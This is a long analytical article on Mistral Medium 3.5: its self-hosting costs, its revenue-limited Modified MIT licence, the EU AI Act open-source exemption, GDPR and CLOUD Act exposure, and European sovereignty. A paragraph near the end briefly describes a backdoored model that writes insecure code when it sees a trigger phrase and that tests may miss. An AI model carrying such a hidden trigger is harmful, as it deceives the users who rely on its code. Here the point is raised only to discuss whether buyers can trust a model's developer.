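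Staff may be the largest cost missing from these figures. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on the server, that adds $2,500 a month and raises the break-even load at $2.74 from 338 to about 444 tokens a second. A backup set of GPUs would double the rent. Companies with large revenue may also have to pay Mistral for a licence.

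## What the licence allows and whom it excludes

A company can use Medium 3.5 for free, including in products it sells, unless its revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. For a company with steady sales, that is $240 million a year. Companies above the limit must get a commercial licence from Mistral or use the model through Mistral's own service.

These terms come from Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Devstral 2. The Medium 3.5 licence probably has the same wording. It has the same name, its file in Mistral AI's Hugging Face repository is about the same length (1.7 kB), and LLM Reference, a directory of models, lists the same limit of $20 million a month. But a matching file size doesn't prove that the wording is the same, so a company near the limit would need to read the file that comes with the weights to be sure.

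### The terms clause by clause

The licence starts much like the ordinary MIT licence. It gives anyone who obtains a copy of the weights free permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell them. The grant covers the weights and their documentation, but not the training data or training code.

The licence's first condition is that anyone who passes on a copy of the model must include Mistral's attribution notice and the text of the licence. A company that only offers a chatbot over the web passes on no weights, so it doesn't have to show Mistral's name to its users.

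The second condition is the revenue limit, about €17 million a month at September's exchange rate. Above it, a company may not exercise "any rights under this license". The ban therefore covers internal tests and non-commercial research as well as products. The limit applies to the "global consolidated" revenue of the user's company or employer, which is the combined sales of a parent company and the companies it controls.

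The limit also applies to derivatives, modifications and combined works, whether they come from Mistral or from someone else. The clause refers to "this restriction in (b)", but the conditions are numbered 1 and 2 and there is no (b). The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft, and it does little harm because the revenue limit is the only restriction it could refer to.

A company above the limit can use the model in two ways. It can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may grant "at its sole discretion", so Mistral can refuse or set any price. It can also use Mistral's hosted service, but only while Mistral offers the model there. Mistral has deprecated Medium 3.5, so a large company that wants to keep using it should not count on the hosted service.

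The deprecation doesn't affect companies below the limit in the same way. The licence has no end date and no clause that lets Mistral withdraw it, but it doesn't explicitly make the rights irrevocable. Mistral provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability for damage, which would include damage from faults like the configuration error at launch. The model card also prohibits using the model to violate other people's rights, including intellectual property rights.

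### Who can use the model for free

The table applies the text to typical users.

| User | Free use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer with paying clients | Yes | The licence allows commercial use, and the freelancer's own revenue counts |
| Start-up selling a product | Yes | Until its monthly revenue exceeds $20 million |
| Company with $100 million a year | Usually | It averages $8.3 million a month |
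| Company with $300 million a year | Usually not | It averages $25 million a month |
| That company's employee, at home | No, read literally | The employer's revenue counts |
| That company's outside contractor | Depends | The client needs permission if it runs the model itself |
| Large public hospital | Probably not | It is an employer with a large income |
| Ministry | Unclear | It may have no revenue in the ordinary sense |
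| Small cloud host | Yes | The licence allows hosting for others |
| Firm using someone else's fine-tune | As for the original | The limit applies to derivatives |

Because the limit depends on a single month, a company can gain and lose permission during the year. A toy maker with $120 million in annual sales might make $30 million of that in December. It would lose the right to run the model in January and regain it in February. Companies often need weeks to close their monthly accounts, so they may not know at the start of a month whether they are still allowed to use the model.

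A growing start-up faces the same problem permanently. The licence has no grace period, so the start-up loses its rights to Medium 3.5 at the end of any month in which its revenue exceeds $20 million. It then has to negotiate with Mistral while its product depends on the model. The safest course is to agree on a price well before that month.

The licence doesn't make clear whether a subsidiary must count its parent group's revenue. The phrase "global consolidated" revenue suggests that it must, so that a large corporation can't avoid the limit by giving the model to a small subsidiary. But the clause refers to the revenue of "your company", and a subsidiary's own consolidated accounts include only the companies below it. A minority investor's revenue shouldn't count on either reading, because such investors don't normally consolidate the start-ups they invest in.

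Read literally, the clause about employers bars a bank clerk from running the model on a home computer as a hobby, because the bank earns too much. Mistral may have meant to cover only work done for the employer, but the clause isn't limited to that.

Contractors are not employees, so a contractor's own revenue counts. If the contractor runs Medium 3.5 on its own machine and delivers finished code or a report, the client never has a copy of the model, and the licence places no conditions on the model's output. If the contractor installs the model on the client's servers, the client is running it and needs its own permission.

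A small software company may sell a product with the weights inside, but a customer above the limit may not use it without a licence from Mistral. A vendor whose customers are mostly banks or insurers therefore gains little from its own right to use the model for free.

Public bodies are the hardest case, because the licence defines neither "company" nor "revenue". A hospital that receives $600 million a year from insurers and the state takes in $50 million a month. It may not be a company, but it employs its staff, and an employer's revenue counts. A ministry is usually funded by parliament, and that funding may not count as revenue, although a finance ministry's tax receipts are called revenue. Public bodies should get a written answer from Mistral on whether the licence covers them, especially if they choose the model for digital sovereignty.

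A cloud host below the revenue limit can sell access to Medium 3.5 and compete directly with Mistral, but large cloud companies need an agreement to do this. NVIDIA offers a hosted trial of the model and says the Modified MIT License governs its use. Since NVIDIA's revenue is far above the limit, it presumably has a separate agreement with Mistral. It is less clear whether a large company may buy access from a small host. The customer would hold no copy of the weights, but the only hosted alternative the licence mentions is Mistral's own service.

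Fine-tuned and quantised versions carry the same revenue limit as the original. A company with $300 million in annual revenue is still excluded if it downloads one of RecViking's compressed copies, and an uploader who mistakenly labels a copy as plain MIT doesn't give anyone extra rights.

The limit excludes many companies that would save money by self-hosting. In the earlier example of a chat assistant on rented GPUs, running a server around the clock became cheaper than the API at about 2,700 employees. A company of that size is below the limit only if it earns less than about $89,000 per employee a year. With GPUs rented only for working hours, the break-even point was 810 employees. A company of that size is below the limit if it earns less than about $296,000 per employee a year, as many more companies do.

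### Misreports of the licence

The licence includes the right to sell copies, and Mistral's model card explicitly allows commercial use. AI Productivity's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Launches with Open Weights but No Commercial Use* wrongly reported that the licence bans commercial use, even in a freelancer's automation.

*Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face*, from the same website, describes the model as freely available and open for anyone to download and run. Anyone can technically download and run the files, but a company above the limit has no permission to use them.

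NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel documentation misstates the revenue limit as $20 million a year instead of $20 million a month. This makes the limit twelve times as strict and would wrongly exclude most companies with annual revenue between $20 million and $240 million.

### Mistral's licences from 2024 to 2026

Mistral has often changed its licence terms. Its documentation page *Model weights* lists Mistral 7B, Mixtral and several other models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use them commercially. It lists the coding model Codestral under a non-production licence and Mistral Large under a research licence.

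The non-production licence banned supplying the model in the course of any commercial activity, even free of charge. A reply in *License*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user mrfakename, quotes this ban and advises staying away from models under such terms.

Large 2's research licence allowed research and other non-commercial use, and commercial users could pay for Mistral's API instead, as Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*. Anyone who passed on a copy had to include the agreement, and Mistral AI granted rights directly to each recipient.

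| Model | Release | Licence | Free commercial self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Mistral Research License | Nobody |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed weights | Nobody |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Everyone |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Modified MIT | Companies below the revenue limit |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Everyone |
| **Medium 3.5** | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Companies below the revenue limit |
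| Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Everyone who doesn't sell access to the model |

Medium 3.5's licence was clearly better for a small company than those of Large 2 and Medium 3. But a large university could be worse off than under Large 2's licence, which allowed non-commercial research regardless of the institution's income.

The Modified MIT License departs from the Apache 2.0 licence of Large 3 and Small 4, as The Decoder reported, but Mistral had already used the modified licence for Devstral 2, a week after releasing Large 3. It then returned to Apache 2.0 for Small 4. Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 both powered Vibe, so the company may have reserved the stricter terms for models that supported an important product.

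Large 4 has different terms. According to menow.fr, its licence is also a modified MIT licence and allows use, modification and commercialisation, but companies that offer models as a service need a separate agreement. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* attributes the same rule to the model card, and IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes it as a ban on selling API access without a commercial licence. None of the three sources mentions a revenue limit.

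Large 4's new licence excludes different users. A manufacturer with $300 million in annual revenue may run Large 4 on its own servers for free but not Medium 3.5, while a small cloud host may sell access to Medium 3.5 but not to Large 4. The manufacturer still faces a practical obstacle, because Large 4 needs far more memory.

Licences called "modified MIT" can have different terms. The Chinese company Moonshot also used the name for Kimi K2's licence in 2025, with the same figure of $20 million a month as Mistral's. However, Moonshot's threshold applies when a product or service that uses the model exceeds that revenue or 100 million monthly users. The company must then display "Kimi K2" prominently in the product's interface, but it needs no permission and pays nothing. Airbus could therefore run Kimi K2 internally without asking Moonshot, but it would need Mistral's consent to run Medium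 3.5.

### Whether Medium 3.5 is open source

Mistral AI's launch announcement uses the term "open weights", which is accurate. The model card calls the licence an "open-source license" with exceptions for companies with large revenue, but those exceptions mean the licence isn't open source by the usual definition.

The non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the definition of open source that most of the software industry uses. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, including business. The ordinary MIT licence meets this standard. Mistral's version doesn't, even though most companies fall below its size limit, because it withholds every right from those above it.

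Medium 3.5 also fails the OSI's separate definition for AI, for a different reason. The OSI, quoted by IntuitionLabs, says open weights "differ significantly from Open Source AI" because they come without the training code, data and documentation others need to study and rebuild the model.

Small companies can run and adapt both Medium 3.5 and Large 3, but outsiders cannot reproduce either model. A more permissive licence would let larger companies use Medium 3.5 too, but it would not make the model reproducible. Large 3 already has an Apache 2.0 licence, yet the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) found no training code and no information on the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning.

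Some organisations let their developers use any software with an OSI-approved licence and send everything else to their lawyers. Medium 3.5 would need legal review at these organisations because its licence, despite having "MIT" in its name, is not OSI-approved.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the duties it imposes on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Mistral almost certainly can't claim this exemption for Medium 3.5 under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

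To qualify, a provider has to let everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission accepts requirements such as attribution and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. It gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes
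- prohibiting distribution of the model
- restricting use above a certain number of users
- requiring separate commercial licences for specific uses

A limit on company revenue isn't on this list. Mistral could argue that it differs from a limit on the number of users because it depends on the company's size rather than how widely the company uses the model. But the guidelines also require that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions, and companies above the limit can't.

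The rule on monetisation is an even bigger obstacle. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, and the Commission's examples include dual licensing that requires payment for "use over a certain scale". Mistral's arrangement is very similar, since smaller companies can use the model for free but larger ones need a commercial licence. Its paid API would not rule out the exemption on its own, because the Commission allows optional paid services alongside a free model.

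Large 4 probably fails the conditions too, because companies that sell access to it need a separate commercial licence. The Apache 2.0 licence of Large 3 and Small 4 meets them.

Losing the exemption has limited consequences for Mistral. It must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and it must give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. The exemption also frees open-source providers from appointing a representative in the EU, but that duty never applied to Mistral because it covers only companies from outside the EU. Every provider, open source or not, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

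Companies that build on Medium 3.5 may even benefit, because they are entitled to documentation that an exempt provider could withhold. They don't usually take over Mistral's duties by fine-tuning the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

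In any case, the exemption would not apply if Medium 3.5 counted as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when total training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 128 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 13 trillion tokens. Mistral's model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. If Mistral started from the weights of an older model, the compute used to train that model would count as well.

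The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently. But the Commission also enforces it, and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral would therefore take a considerable risk by relying on the exemption.

### Objections and the commercial reason

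Some users disliked the licence from the start. One titled a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page "This modified MIT stinks." Critics can fairly object that the name is misleading. Developers know MIT as a licence they don't need to read, but under Mistral's version a company can lose all its rights from one month to the next. Calling it a "community licence" or "revenue-limited licence" would have prevented some of the confusion in the press.

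Mistral's discretion over commercial licences is a more serious problem for companies near the limit. They can't calculate what the model will cost them in future, because the licence doesn't set a price or guarantee that Mistral will agree to one. Apache-licensed models such as Small 4 don't carry this risk.

The limit makes sense as a way to earn money from customers who can afford to pay. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026) reports that Mistral earns its revenue from hosted models and development tools. It has more than 125 enterprise clients, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, whose revenues are far above the limit. If they could run Medium 3.5 for free, Mistral would have less to sell them. Small companies would pay little in licence fees, and some may become paying customers as they grow.

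Large 4's licence protects this income differently, by barring other hosts from selling access to the model without Mistral's agreement. Mistral gives up licence fees from large companies that run the model for their own use, but this may cost it little, because few companies have the hardware for a trillion-parameter model and the rest have to buy access from Mistral or a host it has licensed.

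## The French presentation as sovereign and private, and how far it holds

A company that runs Medium 3.5 on its own servers can keep every prompt to itself, as the most enthusiastic French coverage promised. The prompts leave the company if it uses Mistral's own apps, which send them to Mistral, or a copy hosted by an American cloud company. The model also lets European users avoid relying on American AI developers, though they still rely on American chips.

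### Four French articles

Developpez.com, a site for programmers, covered the launch by 30 April. Its headline, *Le modèle d'IA français Mistral Medium 3.5*, says the model beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The free part of the article, a short history of Mistral and a translation of the announcement, makes no claim about sovereignty or privacy.

InformatiqueNews, which writes for IT managers, thought that hosting on four GPUs would appeal to IT directors who had faced high running costs and worried about sovereignty. It found the model's mix of price, performance and openness among the most attractive on the market on paper, but wanted to see how the model would perform in production against Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

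Le Café du Geek, a consumer technology site, made the strongest claims in an article published by 7 May. It called Medium 3.5 a "robust and sovereign" alternative to American products and wrote that local installation guarantees that sensitive data never leave a company's servers. A few lines later, it praised Mistral's new coding agents for working on their own in the cloud, without mentioning that the data leave the company when they do. It also presented Mistral as a champion of technological independence and cited its alliance with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as an example of its partnerships.

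Le Café du Geek also made a commercial argument, noting that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost twice as much as Medium 3.5 through the API and scored only two points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, at 79.6%. The site conceded that Mistral didn't have the best scores in general reasoning.

The most critical of the four articles, LeMagIT's *Now Summit : Mistral AI conjugue IA agentique et cloud hybride*, covered Mistral's 28 May event in Paris. It described the company's approach as hybrid, sovereign and open source, but called the model's licence "proprietary" because of the revenue limit and noted that the model ranked behind the Chinese GLM-5.1. It also wrongly said that the dense design needs far less computing power than the sparse design of very large models. Medium 3.5 needs less memory than those models but more arithmetic per token than either Large 3 or Large 4.

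Only Le Café du Geek called the model sovereign and private outright. Four articles from specialist sites are too few to represent the French press as a whole. The sample includes nothing from Le Monde, Les Echos, L'Usine Digitale or Next, any of which may have covered the launch.

Other French coverage in 2026 was about Mistral as a company, and some of it was harsh. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* said the company had clearly fallen behind in the race to build language models. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) said Mistral embodied both the hopes and the limits of a European digital sovereignty yet to be built. It called the French government's new €655 million investment in AI derisory next to American spending. At the end of August, Developpez.com's *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup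 française Mistral AI ?* argued that Mistral had lost ground for lack of computing power and money, and had gone from a direct rival of OpenAI to a specialist in European sovereignty.

Three large technology sites covered Large 4 in October, mainly as a story about competition. Numerama's *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* (Lellouche, 2026) presented it as a comeback after months in which critics had written Mistral off. 01net's *Mistral lance Le Chonk, la nouvelle IA française* (Bayard, 2026) said the model had to prove Europe could compete with ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese models. Clubic's *Le modèle français Mistral Large 4 passe en open source* (Boero, 2026) emphasised coding and cyberdefence.

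### Mistral's own message in April and October

Mistral AI didn't mention sovereignty, privacy or Europe when it announced Medium 3.5, and it presented self-hosting only as a benefit of the model's size. It opened the post with the news that coding agents are moving from the user's laptop to the cloud, which runs counter to keeping data local.

French readers got much the same message. InformatiqueNews quotes a French version of that opening, and Mistral's French catalogue, *Tout commence avec une science de pointe*, recommends Medium 3.5 for its performance, simple deployment and low cost.

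By October, sovereignty had become Mistral's main selling point. Mistral AI announced Large 4 under the heading "Forged in Europe. Built for AI sovereignty." and promised a European deployment that it would operate end to end, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. It also argued that a security team could be in serious trouble if a supplier cut off its model during an attack. "Sovereign AI" had become a main entry in the website's menu, which in early summer had listed products, solutions and models.

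These promises were about Large 4. A customer who used Medium 3.5 through Mistral's API in May could not rely on them.

### The GDPR and the CLOUD Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller" and has the main responsibility for it. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor", and the two need a contract that limits what the processor may do. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU but doesn't ban them. It doesn't protect source code or trade secrets that contain no personal data.

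The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the data are on a server in Europe. The orders serve criminal investigations, and investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages or files.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order alone does not justify handing over personal data from the EU. An American cloud company that receives a US order for such data could therefore have to break either US law or the GDPR. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

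Suppose a lawyer at a small firm in Lyon pastes a client's employment contract into Medium 3.5 and asks for a summary. The contract contains a name, an address and a salary. The table shows who could read the contract and whom American investigators could approach directly.

| Set-up | Who could read the contract | Who could receive a CLOUD Act order |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own servers | The firm | Nobody, as long as no outside provider stores a copy |
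| GPUs rented from a European company | The firm and possibly the host | The host, if it falls under US jurisdiction |
| GPUs rented from an American company | The firm and possibly the host | The host |
| The model as a service on Microsoft's Azure | The firm and Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Mistral's API or apps | The firm, Mistral and possibly its subcontractors | American subcontractors and possibly Mistral |
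| Mistral's apps connected to Outlook | The firm, Mistral and Microsoft | Microsoft and possibly Mistral |

European authorities can issue orders too. A French judge could demand the contract from the firm, from a host in France or from Mistral. American investigators could also ask French authorities for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty, so a European host doesn't put data completely out of American reach.

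### On the firm's own servers

If the firm owns the server, the contract travels over the office network to the GPUs. While the model writes the summary, the KV cache holds its intermediate results, and the server later reuses that memory for other requests. The only lasting copies are those the firm decides to keep, such as chat histories, logs and backups.

The weights can't send the contract to Mistral, because they are only a file of numbers. Any leak would have to come from the software around them. By default, for example, vLLM sends its developers anonymous usage statistics, such as the type of GPU, but no prompts, and an administrator can turn this off. The firm could also disconnect the server from the internet, and Medium 3.5 would still work, unlike a model available only through its developer's API.

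Le Café du Geek was therefore right about self-hosting, but "never" is too strong. An agent that searches the web sends out its search terms, and one that works on GitHub sends code to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, even if the model runs on the firm's own servers. Hackers can also break into those servers. A small firm may protect its machines less well than a professional host would, so moving the data in-house could make it less safe.

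Self-hosting doesn't fulfil the firm's duties under the GDPR either. As the controller, the firm still needs a legal basis for using the client's data, and it has to secure the data and answer requests to see or delete it. It does have one fewer company to check and sign a contract with.

### In a rented cloud

Many organisations can't justify buying four H100s and would rent them. A firm that rents still controls the software, but any contract it gives the model has to be readable in the host's memory while the model works on it. The host has physical control of the machine and could in principle copy the contract. H100s have a confidential-computing mode meant to prevent this, though the firm then has to trust Nvidia's design.

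An order to an American host for a firm's data might produce very little if the firm takes precautions. If the firm keeps no logs on the rented server, no copy of a contract given to the model remains there once the server overwrites its memory. Chat histories on a rented disk are more exposed, but the firm can encrypt them with keys that the host doesn't have.

The firm has less control if it buys the model as a hosted service. Microsoft's Azure catalogue offers Medium 3.5 as "Direct from Azure", and NVIDIA hosts it for trials. An American company then receives each prompt and decides, within its contract, what to log. Although the model is French, the customer is as exposed to the CLOUD Act as one using an American model on Azure. Using a data centre in France wouldn't change this, because the Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not on where they are stored.

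A European host is the better choice for a customer whose main concern is American law. But US courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, so the customer should ask whether the host has American operations or an American parent.

### Through Mistral's own services

Text that users submit through Mistral's API or chat app goes to Mistral. When the user is a business customer, Mistral is normally the processor under the GDPR, and its contract with the customer determines how long it may keep the text and what it may do with it.

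Codersera's *Mistral Medium 3.5 + Le Chat Work Mode (May 2026)* (2026) advertised the model as having European hosting and "no CLOUD Act exposure". Mistral's French nationality makes an American order much less likely to reach it than Microsoft, but does not by itself rule out exposure. The company does business in the United States, and any American subcontractor that stores customers' data would fall under the Act.

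The location of Mistral's servers was also changing. At the event in May, Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technical director, said that a data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris, would handle all of the company's inference (running its models for users). According to LeMagIT, Mistral was to rent 10 megawatts there in the third quarter of 2026, months after Medium 3.5 came out. Its other French site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, had been training models since the start of the year.

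Customers who care where inference runs have to choose the location. Mistral's documentation has a section on regional inference, and Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* treats "sovereign" as a paid extra with a specific meaning in Mistral's contract.

Mistral's cloud coding agents, which it launched on the same day as Medium 3.5, need much more data than a single prompt contains. According to LeMagIT, Mistral copies the customer's code repository into an isolated environment on its own cloud for the session, and afterwards keeps only the files that the project needs to function. The isolation protects the customer's live systems from anything harmful the agent downloads, but it doesn't hide the code from Mistral.

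A developer can also move a session from a laptop to Mistral's cloud with the command "/teleport". The session's history moves too, including whatever the agent has read so far. A company that self-hosts Medium 3.5 for privacy would probably want to block this command, since a single developer could use it to send private data to Mistral.

*Mistral AI rebaptise « Le Chat » en « Vibe »*, also from Developpez.com, lists Google Workspace, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack, GitHub and Notion among the services the office assistant can connect to. American companies own all of these. Connectors are on by default in the assistant's Work mode. Mistral said the assistant asks for approval before sensitive steps such as sending a message or changing data, but it didn't list reading a mailbox as one of them.

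When a firm connects its Outlook email to Mistral's assistant, Mistral gains access to the mail. Microsoft learns nothing new but keeps the access it already had, so using a French assistant makes the firm's data no more private than before.

Customers can use some of Mistral's tools without sending it everything. SiliconANGLE reports that they can run Vibe on their own premises and calls this one of its main advantages in regulated industries. For automated workflows, LeMagIT describes a setup where the programs that do the work run on the customer's machines and Mistral's cloud coordinates them. Mistral may then see when each job runs and whether it succeeds, so customers should check exactly what the two sides exchange.

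Fine-tuning requires the same care. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, encouraged companies at the event to train its open models on decades of their own data. A company can fine-tune the Medium 3.5 weights on its own GPUs. If it uses Forge, Mistral's cloud service for building custom models, it may be giving Mistral its most valuable data.

### Sovereignty: the company and its weights

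Digital sovereignty requires control over data and the ability to keep working if a foreign company or government stops cooperating. Medium 3.5 does better on some parts of this than on others.

As a French company, Mistral answers to French courts and EU regulators. US sanctions could force an American supplier to cut off a European customer, but they would affect Mistral much less directly. For a German or Polish ministry, Mistral is still a foreign company, though it is subject to the same EU law.

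Mistral is also close to the French government. The Armenian-language article *Ինչպես է Էմանուել Մակրոնը Ֆրանսիայի սիրելի արհեստական ինտելեկտին բերել համաշխարհային ասպարեզ* (mitk.am, 2026) reports that the state investment bank Bpifrance was one of Mistral's first investors, and that President Emmanuel Macron offered to telephone France's largest companies to win support for Mistral's partnership with Nvidia. It also raises the question of how the company will fare once Macron leaves office. State support makes Mistral less likely to disappear or move abroad, but it also ties the company's prospects to French politics.

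The open weights are the strongest part of the case for sovereignty. When Mistral AI deprecated Medium 3.5, only API customers had to plan a move on the company's schedule. Nobody can remotely delete downloaded copies, even if Mistral changes its strategy, goes bankrupt or changes owners.

Companies that hold their own copies can't count on Mistral for further corrections like the one it made to the configuration file in May, and the model has no information about events after its training. Hugging Face, which distributes the files, is also an American company, so a careful user would keep a backup. Hugging Face has no control over copies that companies have already downloaded.

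### Sovereignty: chips, software and investors

Medium 3.5 depends on American hardware, since Nvidia and AMD are American companies. Mistral also depends on it in its own data centres, and plans to install Nvidia's next generation of chips in Sweden in 2027.

The US government has already shown that it might ration these chips in Europe. In January 2025, it announced a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including seventeen EU members. France and the other nine were exempt. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect, but a later administration could introduce a similar one.

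Under an export ban, a company could keep using the GPUs it already owns, but it would be harder to replace broken ones or add more. The company would have years to adapt, whereas a customer of an American API could lose access in a day. Because Medium 3.5 needs only four GPUs, a ministry could buy a second set as a reserve, which would be far more expensive with a trillion-parameter model.

Renting GPUs offers less protection than owning them, since the host can end the contract. Choosing a European host avoids depending on an American one, but the European host still has to buy its next chips from Nvidia or AMD, which are both American.

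The software is a smaller concern. vLLM and SGLang are open source, so a company can keep a working version and repair it without anyone's permission. CUDA, the layer that lets programs use Nvidia's GPUs, is an Nvidia product. An installed copy would keep running if Nvidia stopped supplying updates, though security problems would build up. Nvidia's ready-made NIM package is convenient but adds another dependence on the company, which users can avoid by installing vLLM themselves.

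Mistral's investors aren't all European either. Samsung led the €3 billion round in September 2026, and Nvidia, the American fund Salesforce Ventures and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML also invested. mitk.am also mentions money from the European Union. Foreign shareholders could influence Mistral's strategy or press for a sale. But a minority stake doesn't give an investor access to customers' prompts, and it doesn't normally put the company under the CLOUD Act. A customer that has downloaded the weights is safe even if an American company buys Mistral.

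Mistral relies on investors outside Europe partly because of how much money it needs. Chief executive Arthur Mensch says Mistral raised about $6 billion in three years, while other labs raised hundreds of billions (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). Europe might not have had a comparable model if Mistral had accepted only European investors.

The licence is the weakest point for companies above the revenue limit, which need Mistral's permission. Airbus, for example, would replace dependence on an American supplier with dependence on a French one. It might prefer that, since it could negotiate under European law and demand a long contract. But a company that wants to depend on no supplier is better off with the Apache-licensed Small 4.

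### What a European model adds

Every advantage of self-hosting described so far also applies to a Chinese or American model with open weights. If the law firm in Lyon ran Alibaba's smaller but higher-scoring Qwen3.6 27B on its own single GPU, the client's contract would still stay in the building, and Alibaba would have no more access to it than Mistral would if the firm ran Medium 3.5.

Mistral's business supports this point. On 11 August 2026, Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its customers. Selling a Chinese model on a European platform makes sense only if data protection depends more on who runs a model than on who built it. Le Recul also notes that Mistral's flagship had used a Chinese architecture since Large 3 came out in December 2025. This does not harm privacy, since an architecture is a published design. Medium 3.5 has the same dimensions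 as Mistral's own Large 2 from 2024.

A European origin still has some value. Customers can sign a support contract with Mistral, meet its engineers and sue it in a nearby court. When their own server is full, they can also send extra work to Mistral's hosted copy of the model without dealing with a company outside Europe, although the deprecation made this a poor long-term plan for Medium 3.5.

Political risk is another reason. According to Le Recul, Z.ai has been on an American blacklist since January 2025, and four days after Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, Washington announced that it would ask its partners to choose sides. The blacklist restricts American exports to Z.ai but doesn't forbid Europeans to use its models. Even so, a European defence supplier with American customers might well avoid them. Dotson accordingly presents Mistral's open weights as a Western alternative to the large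 Chinese coding models.

A model's training can matter as well. Chinese rules restrict what public AI services may say about politics, and Chinese models often avoid subjects such as Taiwan or repeat the official position. Self-hosting doesn't remove this behaviour, because it is in the weights. It would matter to a newspaper or a foreign ministry, though hardly to a company summarising employment contracts.

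A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare situations, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Tests can easily miss this, and neither Alibaba nor Mistral publishes its full training data. Buyers of Medium 3.5 therefore have to trust Mistral, just as buyers of Qwen have to trust Alibaba. Many European institutions will find it easier to trust a company that answers to EU regulators, but they cannot confirm by inspecting the weights that this trust is justified.

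For a private company that mainly wants to keep its data in-house, Medium 3.5's European origin was probably not worth three extra GPUs. It could be worth it to a ministry or defence contractor that can't use a Chinese model for political reasons, but such a buyer would also have to consider American open models, such as the weaker but cheaper gpt-oss-120b.

### Known deployments

No European company or public body appears to have publicly described running Medium 3.5 on its own servers. LeMagIT names four organisations using Mistral's workflow software: ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM, the public employment agency France Travail and the bank La Banque Postale. That software can run partly on a customer's own machines, but LeMagIT doesn't specify which models the four use or where those models run.

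The customer list on Mistral's website includes HSBC and BMW, but it doesn't show whether they self-host Medium 3.5. They could be using Mistral's API, a different model or a custom one.

Some organisations may have self-hosted Medium 3.5 despite the lack of public examples. Banks and defence companies rarely publish details of their internal systems, and small companies below the revenue limit could download the weights without telling anyone. Timing may also have limited adoption by public bodies, which often need more than six months to test a system, hold a tender and sign a contract. One that began in May could have found Medium 3.5 deprecated before it finished.
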